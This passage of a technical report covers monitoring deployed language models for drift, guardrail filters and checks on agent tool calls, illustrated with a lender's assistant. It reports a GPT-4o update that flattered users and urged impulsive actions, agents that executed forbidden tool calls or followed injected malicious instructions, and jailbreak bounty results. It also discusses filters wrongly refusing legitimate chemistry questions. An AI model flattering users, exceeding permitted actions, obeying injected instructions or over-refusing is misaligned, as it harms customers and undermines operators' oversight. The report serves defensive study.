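| GPT-4 version | Primes correct, of 500 | Composites correct, of 500 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 488 | 352 | 84.0% |
| June | 12 | 499 | 51.1% |

The June version did hardly better than chance, while the March version did much better. This seems to contradict the critics' view that both were equally bad, but the choice of composite numbers probably explains the difference. The critics left out any number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even and therefore easy to recognise as composite.

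More broadly, the critics argued that a model's capability (what it can do) differs from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). The prompt in this test asked the model to think step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, and the June version wrote four. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the 33-point gap appeared only when the March version wrote out its steps. The June version may have kept the ability and needed a different prompt, but the study doesn't prove this, because that version scored poorly with both prompts.

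The code test had a similar problem. The June version of GPT-4 often added text around its code, so the answer would not run as written even if the code was correct. The extra text still causes a failure for an operator whose software runs the answers directly.

The study is also weaker evidence of secret changes than some later papers suggest. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) says the drop in the code test happened "without any version change", but the researchers compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered separately. Their results show how much an update can change a model's answers, which matters to any operator that has to accept updates.

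### OpenAI's withdrawn update, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

In OpenAI's tests before release, the update generally scored well on standard test sets. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. After the release, OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing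 instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests used the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in them. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good.

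### Anthropic's infrastructure faults, August and September 2025

Answers can also get worse when the supplier has not updated the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its Claude models.

| Fault | Started | Effect | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Worse answers to 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour on August 31 | From September 4 |
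| Misconfigured servers | August 25 | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | September 2 |
| A compiler bug | August 25–26 | The software sometimes discarded the most likely next token | September 4 to 12 |

Users began reporting problems in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent. Its own evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

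An average score would have been a poor way to detect the first fault. When the fault affected 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.3 percentage points if accuracy on those requests had dropped from 90% to 50%. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some users got many bad answers while most got none. A test script running from a single account could easily have missed the problem.

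Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. This account and OpenAI's are self-reported, but they are credible on the main point because each company admits that its tests missed a problem that user feedback helped reveal.

### Fixed test prompts

Instead of waiting for complaints, the lender can write test questions with known answers, send them to the model on a schedule and compare the scores. If the assistant normally gets 90% right, the lender might want to detect a fall to 87%. With n questions in each run, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of

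√((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / n) = √(0.2031 / n).

For 200 questions this is 3.2 percentage points, more than the fall itself, and the lender would detect the fall only about 15% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, the lender needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2031 / 0.03² ≈ 1,770 questions in each run.

This assumes that the two runs use different questions. The lender usually needs fewer questions if it repeats the same ones, because most answers will be right both times or wrong both times. If 4% of answers go from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, about 430 questions are enough. If the figures are 8% and 5%, the lender needs about 1,130.

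The lender should therefore first run the test twice on an unchanged model to see how many answers differ between runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues did this, the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. It adds that none of the earlier behavioural studies it reviews, including theirs, states the smallest change its method could detect.

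If the lender runs its questions every day, the betting tests described earlier can limit the false alarms. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) applies tests of this kind to hosted models.

Cost can also be an obstacle. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues describe DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A bank could easily afford such testing, but a volunteer monitoring hundreds of models could not. Fixed prompts also cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. OpenAI's release tests, for example, did not cover sycophancy.

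### Comparing text embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The lender can embed last month's questions and this month's, then compare the two sets of embeddings with a two-sample test such as maximum mean discrepancy. The test could detect data drift, such as many customers starting to ask about payment holidays.

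It can also embed the assistant's answers to fixed prompts and compare old answers with new ones in the same way, without knowing the correct answers. An alarm would mean the model's answers have probably changed.

But they may not have become worse. A switch to shorter answers could trigger an alarm without making any of them wrong. The comparison could also miss an error, because "you can repay early without a fee" and "you cannot repay early without a fee" may get very similar embeddings, although one of them could cost a customer money. The lender must also use the same embedding model for old and new texts, or the comparison will mostly measure the difference between the models.

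*Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a two-sample test on a model's answers to check whether a supplier is serving the expected model. The test usually compares texts token by token rather than by meaning.

### Cheap tests for any change

Some methods look for any change in the model, whether or not it affects quality. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They repeat this several times, average the results and compare them with earlier averages.

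The tests of this method used five small open models with slight changes, such as further training or random noise. The AUC measures how well each method separates changed models from unchanged ones. The costs are for hourly monitoring over a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
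| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not need them. It searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. At a temperature of zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, but these "border inputs" sometimes produce one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one of them stops appearing.

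The method sends each of five border inputs three times. If the two tokens are equally likely and nothing has changed, the three replies to one input will match a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five inputs only about once in 1,000 checks. In tests, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The researchers found border inputs for 78% of 131 commercial services.

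Both groups also monitored real services. The log-probability method checked 189 of them hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none on the 19 run by OpenAI. Two suppliers declined to give details and two did not reply, so most of these changes remain unconfirmed. The border-input method found eight changes on 53 services in 23 days. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, in which the supplier reported replacing a Mistral model with a different one.

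These methods can detect a single step of further training, which customers might never notice. The lender could use one as a cheap hourly check and run its full set of test questions only after an alarm. The hourly check would still miss some harmful faults. When Anthropic was misdirecting 0.8% of requests, a check that sent 24 random requests a day would have included a misdirected one on only about one day in six.

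### When the scoring model changes

Checking thousands of free-text answers by hand is expensive, so many operators have a second language model, called a judge, score them. Suppose the judge passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and the supplier then replaces it with a stricter version that passes 91% of good answers and 10% of bad ones.

| Assistant's answers that are really good | Old judge passes | New judge passes |
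|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.5% | 82.9% |
| 87% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

Replacing the judge lowers the score by 4.6 percentage points even though the assistant has not changed. A real fall from 90% to 87% lowers the score by about half as much, 2.25 points, because the judge makes mistakes. Detecting that fall therefore takes about 3,600 answers in each run, instead of the 1,770 needed with a judge that makes none.

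*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have scored. The current judge keeps rescoring these answers alongside the live ones. Since the anchor answers never change, a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge. One betting test monitors the live scores, and another monitors the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on the anchor set. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or soon after the other test, the method attributes the drift to the judge.

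When Li switched the judge from one Gemini model to another, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When he gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method did so in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. However, Li's method attributes the alarms to the judge whenever both tests raise them close together, so it could miss a real decline that happens at the same time as a change in the judge.

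A newer version of a judge model can be stricter or more lenient than the old one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient. The newer Gemma was stricter on specially chosen anchor proposals, but on ordinary ones the difference could have been chance. The newer Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so an operator reading a few of them might not have noticed that the scores had become useless.

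Zhang and Yang recommend a trial of about 200 calls before adopting a new judge. If the new judge's scores have only moved up or down, the operator can adjust them. If the ranking has changed, the operator needs to rescore the old answers, and if nearly everything gets the same score, the operator shouldn't use the new judge. Zhang and Yang finalized the exact thresholds after seeing some of their results, but the thresholds also gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of models. The Gemma result suggests that the lender should choose anchor answers that resemble its ordinary ones, because unusual anchors can exaggerate the effect of a new judge.

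### Pinned versions

Many suppliers let customers pin a model by requesting a particular dated version instead of the newest one. Without pinning, customers may get a different model under the same general name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice under a general name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

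Pinning a model's version does not necessarily fix the hardware and software that run it, which is where Anthropic's faults occurred. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) therefore argues for checking whether a service with the same dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, still has the configuration that was evaluated. The log-probability study monitored this version on OpenAI's service from June to December 2025 and detected no change, though a small change could have fallen short of its strict alarm threshold.

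Suppliers also retire old versions. OpenAI kept them for only a few months in 2023, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that operators treat each new version like any other software update and test it before accepting it. Before the supplier retires the old version, the lender could send the same questions to both versions, score the answers with the same judge, and rewrite its prompts if necessary.

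## Filters on what language models read and write, since 2023

The lender can use test prompts to detect changes in its assistant, but it needs guardrails to stop harmful answers from reaching customers. These check each request and answer as it passes through.

### One request through a guarded assistant

Suppose a customer asks whether she can repay her loan early, and includes her card number.

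1. An input check examines the message. It could block the message, but here it only masks the card number.
2. The language model writes an answer.
3. An output check examines the answer, perhaps for another customer's details or a false statement about fees.
4. The system releases the answer, rewrites the faulty part, or sends a refusal instead.

The model may also refuse some requests itself, because suppliers train it to do so. A separate filter is easier to change. An operator can update a small filter every week, whereas retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so the model's training can lag months behind new kinds of misuse. An assistant that could also change a customer's account would need further checks on those actions.

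The simplest filters look for fixed patterns, such as 16 digits in a row or a word on a banned list. They take about a millisecond, and staff can see which rule blocked a message. But a ban on the word "kill" would block a customer who wants to "kill a direct debit" and let through a threat that uses other words. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) therefore combines fast pattern rules with a language model, which costs more to run but can consider context when the rules give no clear answer.

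### Llama Guard

A trained classifier can take account of meaning as well as wording. Meta released a widely used one, Llama Guard, in December 2023 (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). This seven-billion-parameter language model receives a list of prohibited categories, a conversation, and an instruction to classify either the user's message or the assistant's reply. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories violated. The probability that the first word is "unsafe" serves as a score, so an operator can choose how strict to be.

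Judging the user's prompt and the model's reply separately matters because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo.

Meta's staff labelled 13,997 prompts and responses in six categories, including violence, weapons and criminal planning, and used three-quarters of them to train a filter model. They sometimes removed a category from the model's instructions and relabelled the examples that violated it as safe. This taught the model to apply the categories listed in its instructions, so a lender could substitute its own.

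The table shows each filter's area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect filter scores 1, and a filter that guesses at random scores about the fraction of test messages that are harmful.

| Filter | Llama Guard's test prompts | OpenAI's moderation prompts | ToxicChat, real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
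| Perspective, a tool for online comments | 0.728 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard and OpenAI's tool each did best on data labelled under its own maker's policy. All three filters scored lowest on ToxicChat, where Llama Guard fell to 0.626. Nearly half of the prompts in Meta's dataset were unsafe. If ToxicChat has a smaller share of unsafe prompts, that alone would lower the scores.

Adding category descriptions and a few examples to Llama Guard's instructions raised its score on OpenAI's data from 0.837 to 0.872. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Llama Guard still depends on how the underlying model interprets each category. Llama Guard's own data had few examples for some categories, with only 89 prompts about suicide and self-harm. All the examples were in English, and Inan and colleagues don't guarantee good results in other languages.

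### NeMo Guardrails

Llama Guard judges whether a message is harmful, but a lender also wants its assistant to keep to certain subjects and procedures. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) at Nvidia, the chip maker, released a toolkit for this called *NeMo Guardrails*. Developers write dialogue rules in a simple language, Colang, and the toolkit applies them in three steps:

1. A language model summarises the customer's message as a short standard phrase, such as "ask about early repayment". The toolkit helps by showing it the most similar examples that the developer has written.
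2. If the phrase matches a rule, the rule sets the next step, such as looking up the repayment fee. Otherwise the language model chooses a step.
3. The language model writes a reply that carries out that step.

A question about politics could lead to the step "inform cannot answer". Mistakes often begin when the model summarizes the request as a short phrase. If the closest stored examples are misleading, it may choose the wrong phrase and trigger the wrong rule or no rule at all. In tests on banking questions, the toolkit needed at least three examples of each kind of request to work well.

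The toolkit can also ask a language model whether an answer follows from a source document. This could catch the false statement about fees, but the check was right only about 80% of the time on a test where guessing would give 50%. For questions without a source document, the toolkit can generate several answers and check whether they agree, though a mistake that the model repeats in every answer would still pass. On 20 questions with false premises, the agreement check raised the share that GPT-3.5 handled acceptably from 65% to 95%.

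To filter harmful content, the toolkit asks a language model a yes-or-no question about each message and each reply. With both checks, the system blocked close to 99% of harmful requests and 2% of helpful ones. GPT-3.5 blocked 93% of harmful requests when it relied on its own training. The three dialogue steps roughly triple the time and cost of an answer. Rebedea and colleagues advise against relying on the toolkit alone for safety.

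### Why most flags can be wrong

Nvidia's test set contained equal numbers of harmful and helpful requests. In real use, harmful requests are rare, so even if a filter blocks only 2% of helpful requests, these can make up a large share of everything it blocks.

Suppose an assistant receives a million requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones produces

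0.95 × 1,000 = 950 correct flags, and 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 false ones.

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or 8.7%, are correct. Catching every harmful request would raise that share only to 9.1%, while reducing the false-flag rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

The same effect is milder in tests where a larger share of the content is harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a filter that misses unsafe responses at a higher rate than it wrongly flags safe ones. But only 16.6% of the responses in its multilingual test are unsafe, so it still produces more false positives than misses.

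A second, more accurate filter can remove most of the false flags. It examines only the requests that the first filter flags, so the operator can use a model that needs more compute. The first filter can also be more sensitive, since its flags alone no longer block requests. For example, the first filter might now flag 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and the second might confirm 96% of the flagged requests that are harmful and 1% of those that are harmless.

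| | Single filter | Sensitive first filter | After the second filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged, of 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 950 |
| Harmless requests flagged, of 999,000 | 9,990 | 49,950 | 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.7% | 1.9% | 66% |

The two filters together catch as many harmful requests as the single one, with a twentieth of the false flags, and the expensive model examines only 5% of the traffic. These figures assume that the second filter wrongly confirms only 1% of the harmless requests flagged by the first. If it confirmed 5%, only 28% of the final flags would be right, so the two filters should make different mistakes.

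### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a single detailed answer could matter a great deal. The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards on most questions in an area.

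Real examples of such requests are scarce, so Anthropic generated its training data from written rules, which it calls a constitution:

1. Staff list prohibited content, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as explaining school chemistry.
2. A language model without safety training writes questions covering both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, and another model adds simulated attacks.
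4. Staff add a pool of ordinary harmless conversations, which they collected from contractors rather than customers.
5. Two language models learn from this data, one to classify inputs and the other outputs.

Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the lists and generating new data. Without the list of permitted content, the filters block too much.

Users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output filter can't wait for the end. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. In training, the estimate after token t is

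p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t),

where s_t is the filter's score at that token and ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three-quarters of training. Early on, the filter learns from every token's score, which keeps training stable. Later, only the highest score so far counts, as in real use. If the scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, the answer stops at the second token, and the low third score can't undo that.

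Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype guarded by filters. An estimated 183 people actively participated, spending more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. One report seemed to succeed, but a software error had sent participants up to 128 more tokens after a filter flagged an answer. This error resembled Knight Capital's unconnected trading limit, in that the system failed to act on a correct check.

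The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to deploy. An improved version, designed to block content about chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%. It required 23.7% more computation and refused an extra 0.38% of traffic, a figure based on only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations.

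The thousands of hours of human testing were on the prototype, whereas the low refusal rate comes from the later version, which had a narrower set of rules and was tested only against automated attacks. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

### The 2026 successor

The original output filter examined answers without the questions, which is a weakness because "yes, twice a day" may be good or bad advice depending on what the user asked. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, replaced the two filters with one that examines each answer in the context of the conversation. The new filter was harder to defeat but used 50% more compute, so they added a first stage that needs little compute.

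A small language model served as the first stage and passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. The small model costs about a third as much to run, so the total was 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the larger model on all traffic, with most of that coming from the first stage.

The final system uses a linear probe instead. A probe calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already produced internally while writing its answer, so it costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter, and 0.43/0.055 is about 8, which matches the further saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. For those cases, the final score combines both stages:

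z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

The combination outperformed either part alone, partly because the errors of the probe and the larger filter were more independent than those of two ordinary filters. Training averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it. It also gave the most weight to the tokens that looked most harmful, so that the probe would not learn to flag the harmless opening of an answer that turns harmful later.

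| | 2025 prototype | 2025 improved version | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic refused | about 44% | 0.38 points more than without filters | 0.05% |
| Computing cost | not given | 23.7% on top of the guarded model | about a fortieth of running one large filter on everything |
| Human testing | over 3,000 hours | none, automated attacks only | about 1,736 hours |
| Result | no report answered all ten questions at half detail | under 5% of attacks succeeded | no attack answered all eight questions at half detail |

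The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates what the new design achieved, because the older design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it with newer settings. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system ran silently on real traffic, and it includes both correct and mistaken refusals. If ten in every million requests sought help with such weapons, at most 2% of the refusals would be correct.

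The evidence that the successor is harder to defeat is encouraging but thin. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If both systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time. Determined users can defeat filters. Expert testers outside the bounty programme defeated the version that used a small language model as its first stage, although it took them substantial effort.

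### Over-blocking

The usual complaint about filters is that they refuse legitimate questions, and an average refusal rate can hide how often this happens in particular subjects. The 2025 filters wrongly refused chemistry questions more often than other requests, and the 2026 probe, tested alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model filters did. If 1% of a service's requests were about chemistry and all the refusals were of those requests, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that one chemistry question in 20 was refused.

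Supporters of filters can reply that over-blocking is largely a design problem, since longer lists of permitted content and a second stage have reduced it greatly. They can also argue that a harmful answer usually does much more harm than a wrongful refusal. The single filter in the earlier example refuses 9,990 harmless requests to stop 950 harmful ones, so it is worthwhile only if a harmful answer does more than about 10.5 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That ratio is easy to accept for weapons but not for rude language. Adding the second stage lowers the required ratio to about 0.5.

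The reply is therefore strong for a well-tested filter aimed at severe harm, and much weaker for a broad, single-stage filter. Instead of refusing the 1,450 requests that both stages flag, a lender could also pass them to its staff, which would be much harder with the single filter's 10,940 flags.

### Filters become outdated

A filter is a deployed model, so its inputs can drift. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dated between February and December 2023. They trained a filter on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They assume a prompt's correct label never changes, so in this report's terms the cause is data drift, not concept drift.

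Each week, the filter labelled the new prompts itself and was retrained using those labels. With false flags held at 0.1%, this cut the share of jailbreaks missed from about 4% to 0.3%, as good as retraining with human labels. The method worked because the prompts changed gradually. Piet and colleagues expect it to fail against a completely new kind of attack, which the filter would label harmless and then learn to accept.

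The researchers' data probably understate the problem. They drew most of the jailbreaks from just 76 templates, which they sampled by popularity on a website, and they assumed attackers were not trying to defeat this particular filter.

Public test sets can also make filters look better than they are. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared filters' results on public and newly written prompts. Filters did worse on the new prompts, and the one with the best overall accuracy had the largest drop. That filter may have learned the style of the public tests or been trained on some of their prompts.

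Some filters classify embeddings from another model, so they can fail when a supplier updates that model. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that accuracy could collapse after a shift of only 1% to 2% in the embeddings, while the filter's confidence stayed high. The shifts were simulated, but the paper's recommendation to retrain and retest the filter with every model version is sensible. Anthropic's probe probably needs this too, because it relies on the internal numbers of one particular model.

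### Filters in other languages

A lender that starts serving customers in another language also changes its filter's inputs. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports F1 scores, given here out of 100, for several filters on the same set of multilingual prompts.

| Filter | English | Japanese | Indonesian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 53.1 | 41.5 | 17.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.8 | 67.2 | 61.8 | 50.9 |
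| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict setting | 92.1 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

WildGuard would rank first on an English test but is nearly useless in Arabic. Llama Guard 3 is consistently poor across all four languages on this test. It did better on the tests in *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025), where the 8-billion-parameter version scored between 75 and 80 in six languages on one benchmark. The 1-billion-parameter version varied more, from 62 to 73.

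Newer filters have narrowed the gap between major languages. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that the largest Qwen3Guard scored between about 86 and 90 on one set of prompts, depending on the language. But filters still perform worse in languages with less training data. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests filters on African languages, found that every family of models did best in English, and warns that English results overstate the protection in other languages. *HaloGuard 2.0* misses 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi, even though it scores higher overall than larger filters.

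A model that relies on its own training to refuse requests can be less safe in English than in other languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examined 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. Safety declined unevenly, and some models did worse in English. One possible reason is that the test prompts were written in English, so the attacks may have worked best in their original wording. The lender needs to test each language separately, preferably with prompts written by native speakers.

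### Monitoring the filter itself

Like other deployed models, a filter can become less accurate without anyone noticing, and periodic checks may not find the problem for days or weeks. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) therefore proposes monitoring the filter's outputs with sequential tests, but it evaluated the parts of its system only separately.

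*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses essentially a CUSUM. Its monitor estimates how likely each filter decision is to be correct, counts the decisions with low scores, and raises an alarm when they accumulate faster than normal. In the tests, a new kind of request gradually grew to 30% of traffic. The designers allowed a 30% chance of a false alarm over 19,000 requests. For an assistant with 19,000 requests a day, that would mean a false alarm about every three days, which may be too many if each one requires an investigation. The false-alarm test also reused data from the monitor's development, so the real rate could be higher.

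Estimates of correctness can also help with individual decisions. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains or prompts a second model to predict when a filter is wrong, and tests it on new datasets. The most consistent method was 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate at identifying right and wrong decisions than assuming that the filter was always right. The benefit was generally smaller for more accurate filters because they make fewer errors. The lender could send doubtful decisions to its staff, whose answers would also provide new labels for retraining the filter.

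## Checks on what AI agents do, since 2025

A text filter can stop the lender's assistant from writing a harmful answer. Suppose the lender also lets the assistant refund fees and correct customers' records. This makes it an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. A request to refund €40 to a card contains nothing that a text filter would flag, but the money could go to the wrong person or be sent twice.

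*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a tool call that is well formed and one that is permitted. Permission can depend on facts that may not appear in the text of the call, such as the state of the account, the agent's earlier actions, what the customer has seen and approved, and whether the agent has already attempted the same operation.

### A refund, step by step

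Suppose a customer says that the lender charged her a €40 late fee twice.

1. The model proposes a refund by writing a structured request with the loan number, the amount and the card. No money moves yet.
2. Software outside the model checks the proposal against the lender's policy. It looks up whether the lender charged the fee twice, whether it has already refunded it, whether the card belongs to the account, and whether the customer has confirmed this refund.
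3. If every check passes, the software reserves the refund in its records and sends the payment.
4. The software logs the proposal, the decision and the outcome.

The second step must use the lender's own records, because the conversation may be wrong. In LeanGuard, text that a tool returns never counts as evidence, so a returned note that the customer has already approved a refund has no effect. A confirmation covers one action with one set of details and can be used only once.

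The reservation comes before the payment because the connection could fail after the bank pays but before it replies. LeanGuard keeps the reservation when the outcome is unknown, so a retry can't pay the refund twice.

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a log that makes later tampering detectable. Each entry contains the proposed action, the model's justification, the decision, the executed action, and a hash of the previous entry. A hash is a short code calculated from a record, and almost any change to the record changes the code. If an employee changed a €400 refund to €40 in the log, the hash stored in the next entry would no longer match the altered entry.

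He and Yu tested a prototype that manages cloud infrastructure. Its policy rules blocked 93% of unsafe proposals, and a check that each action matched its justification stopped the other 7%. The checks added a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. These are the developers' own figures from their own benchmark, but they suggest that actions can be checked before they run without much delay. As with Simplex, the operator needs to trust only the checking software, not the model.

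### Explicit rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing rules on what an AI agent may do. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the action, run a different one, or have a language model re-examine the plan.

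In tests, AgentSpec's rules intercepted over 90% of risky code executions. They also prevented all hazardous actions in ten categories of robot task and all traffic violations in the driving scenarios tested. The checks took milliseconds. These results show how well rules work against anticipated hazards. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead of a person, they caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the robot hazards, and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

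LeanGuard adds a mathematical proof that the software applies the policy correctly. The operator writes the policy in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions, and LeanGuard allows a call only if

(at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no check ends in an error).

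The last condition matters when data are missing. If the refund records are unavailable, a search for earlier refunds finds none. A carelessly written program would treat this as meaning that no refunds had been made, the same kind of mistake that the lender's broken credit-bureau feed caused. LeanGuard blocks the call when the records are unavailable.

Rules can also test whether something was true at the previous relevant event, whether an event has ever happened, or whether a condition has held continuously since some event. The lender could require that the agent has looked up this loan and that the customer has stayed logged in since confirming.

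Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every possible history, the checking program's decision matches the policy's mathematical definition. Lean verifies the proof once, when the operator builds the policy, so this verification doesn't delay individual calls. But the proof can't show that the policy is right. If the lender types €4,000 instead of €400 as its refund limit, LeanGuard will enforce €4,000. The guarantee also assumes that the account data are accurate and that every call that matters goes through the checker.

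LeanGuard was tested on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for shops, airlines and telecom companies, using five Qwen models of different sizes. Without a guard, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden tool calls, in 28 of 1,390 conversations, but with LeanGuard they executed none. Across two guarded versions of the test, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls. Of these, 572 lacked authorisation, often because the customer had not confirmed a change, and 411 came before a required earlier step. Neither problem could be detected from the wording of a single call.

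Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 68.9% when it reported only that a call had not run. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9%, and the difference from 72.7% could be due to chance.

The formal rules covered only part of the written policy. A language model judged the conversations against the full written policy and flagged 9.7% of those without a guard and 6.5% of those with LeanGuard and its hints, although every call in the guarded conversations had passed the formal rules. Some of these flags were the judge's mistakes, and others concerned requirements that nobody had turned into formal rules.

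A second benchmark, DTap, tests whether agents follow malicious instructions, which can come directly from a user or from data that the agent reads. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents had permission only to read data, so their success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Most of the reduction in successful attacks therefore came from forbidding the agents to change anything. The telecom results are more encouraging. Legitimate tasks there rarely required changes, so the success rate on those tasks stayed at about 75%, while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

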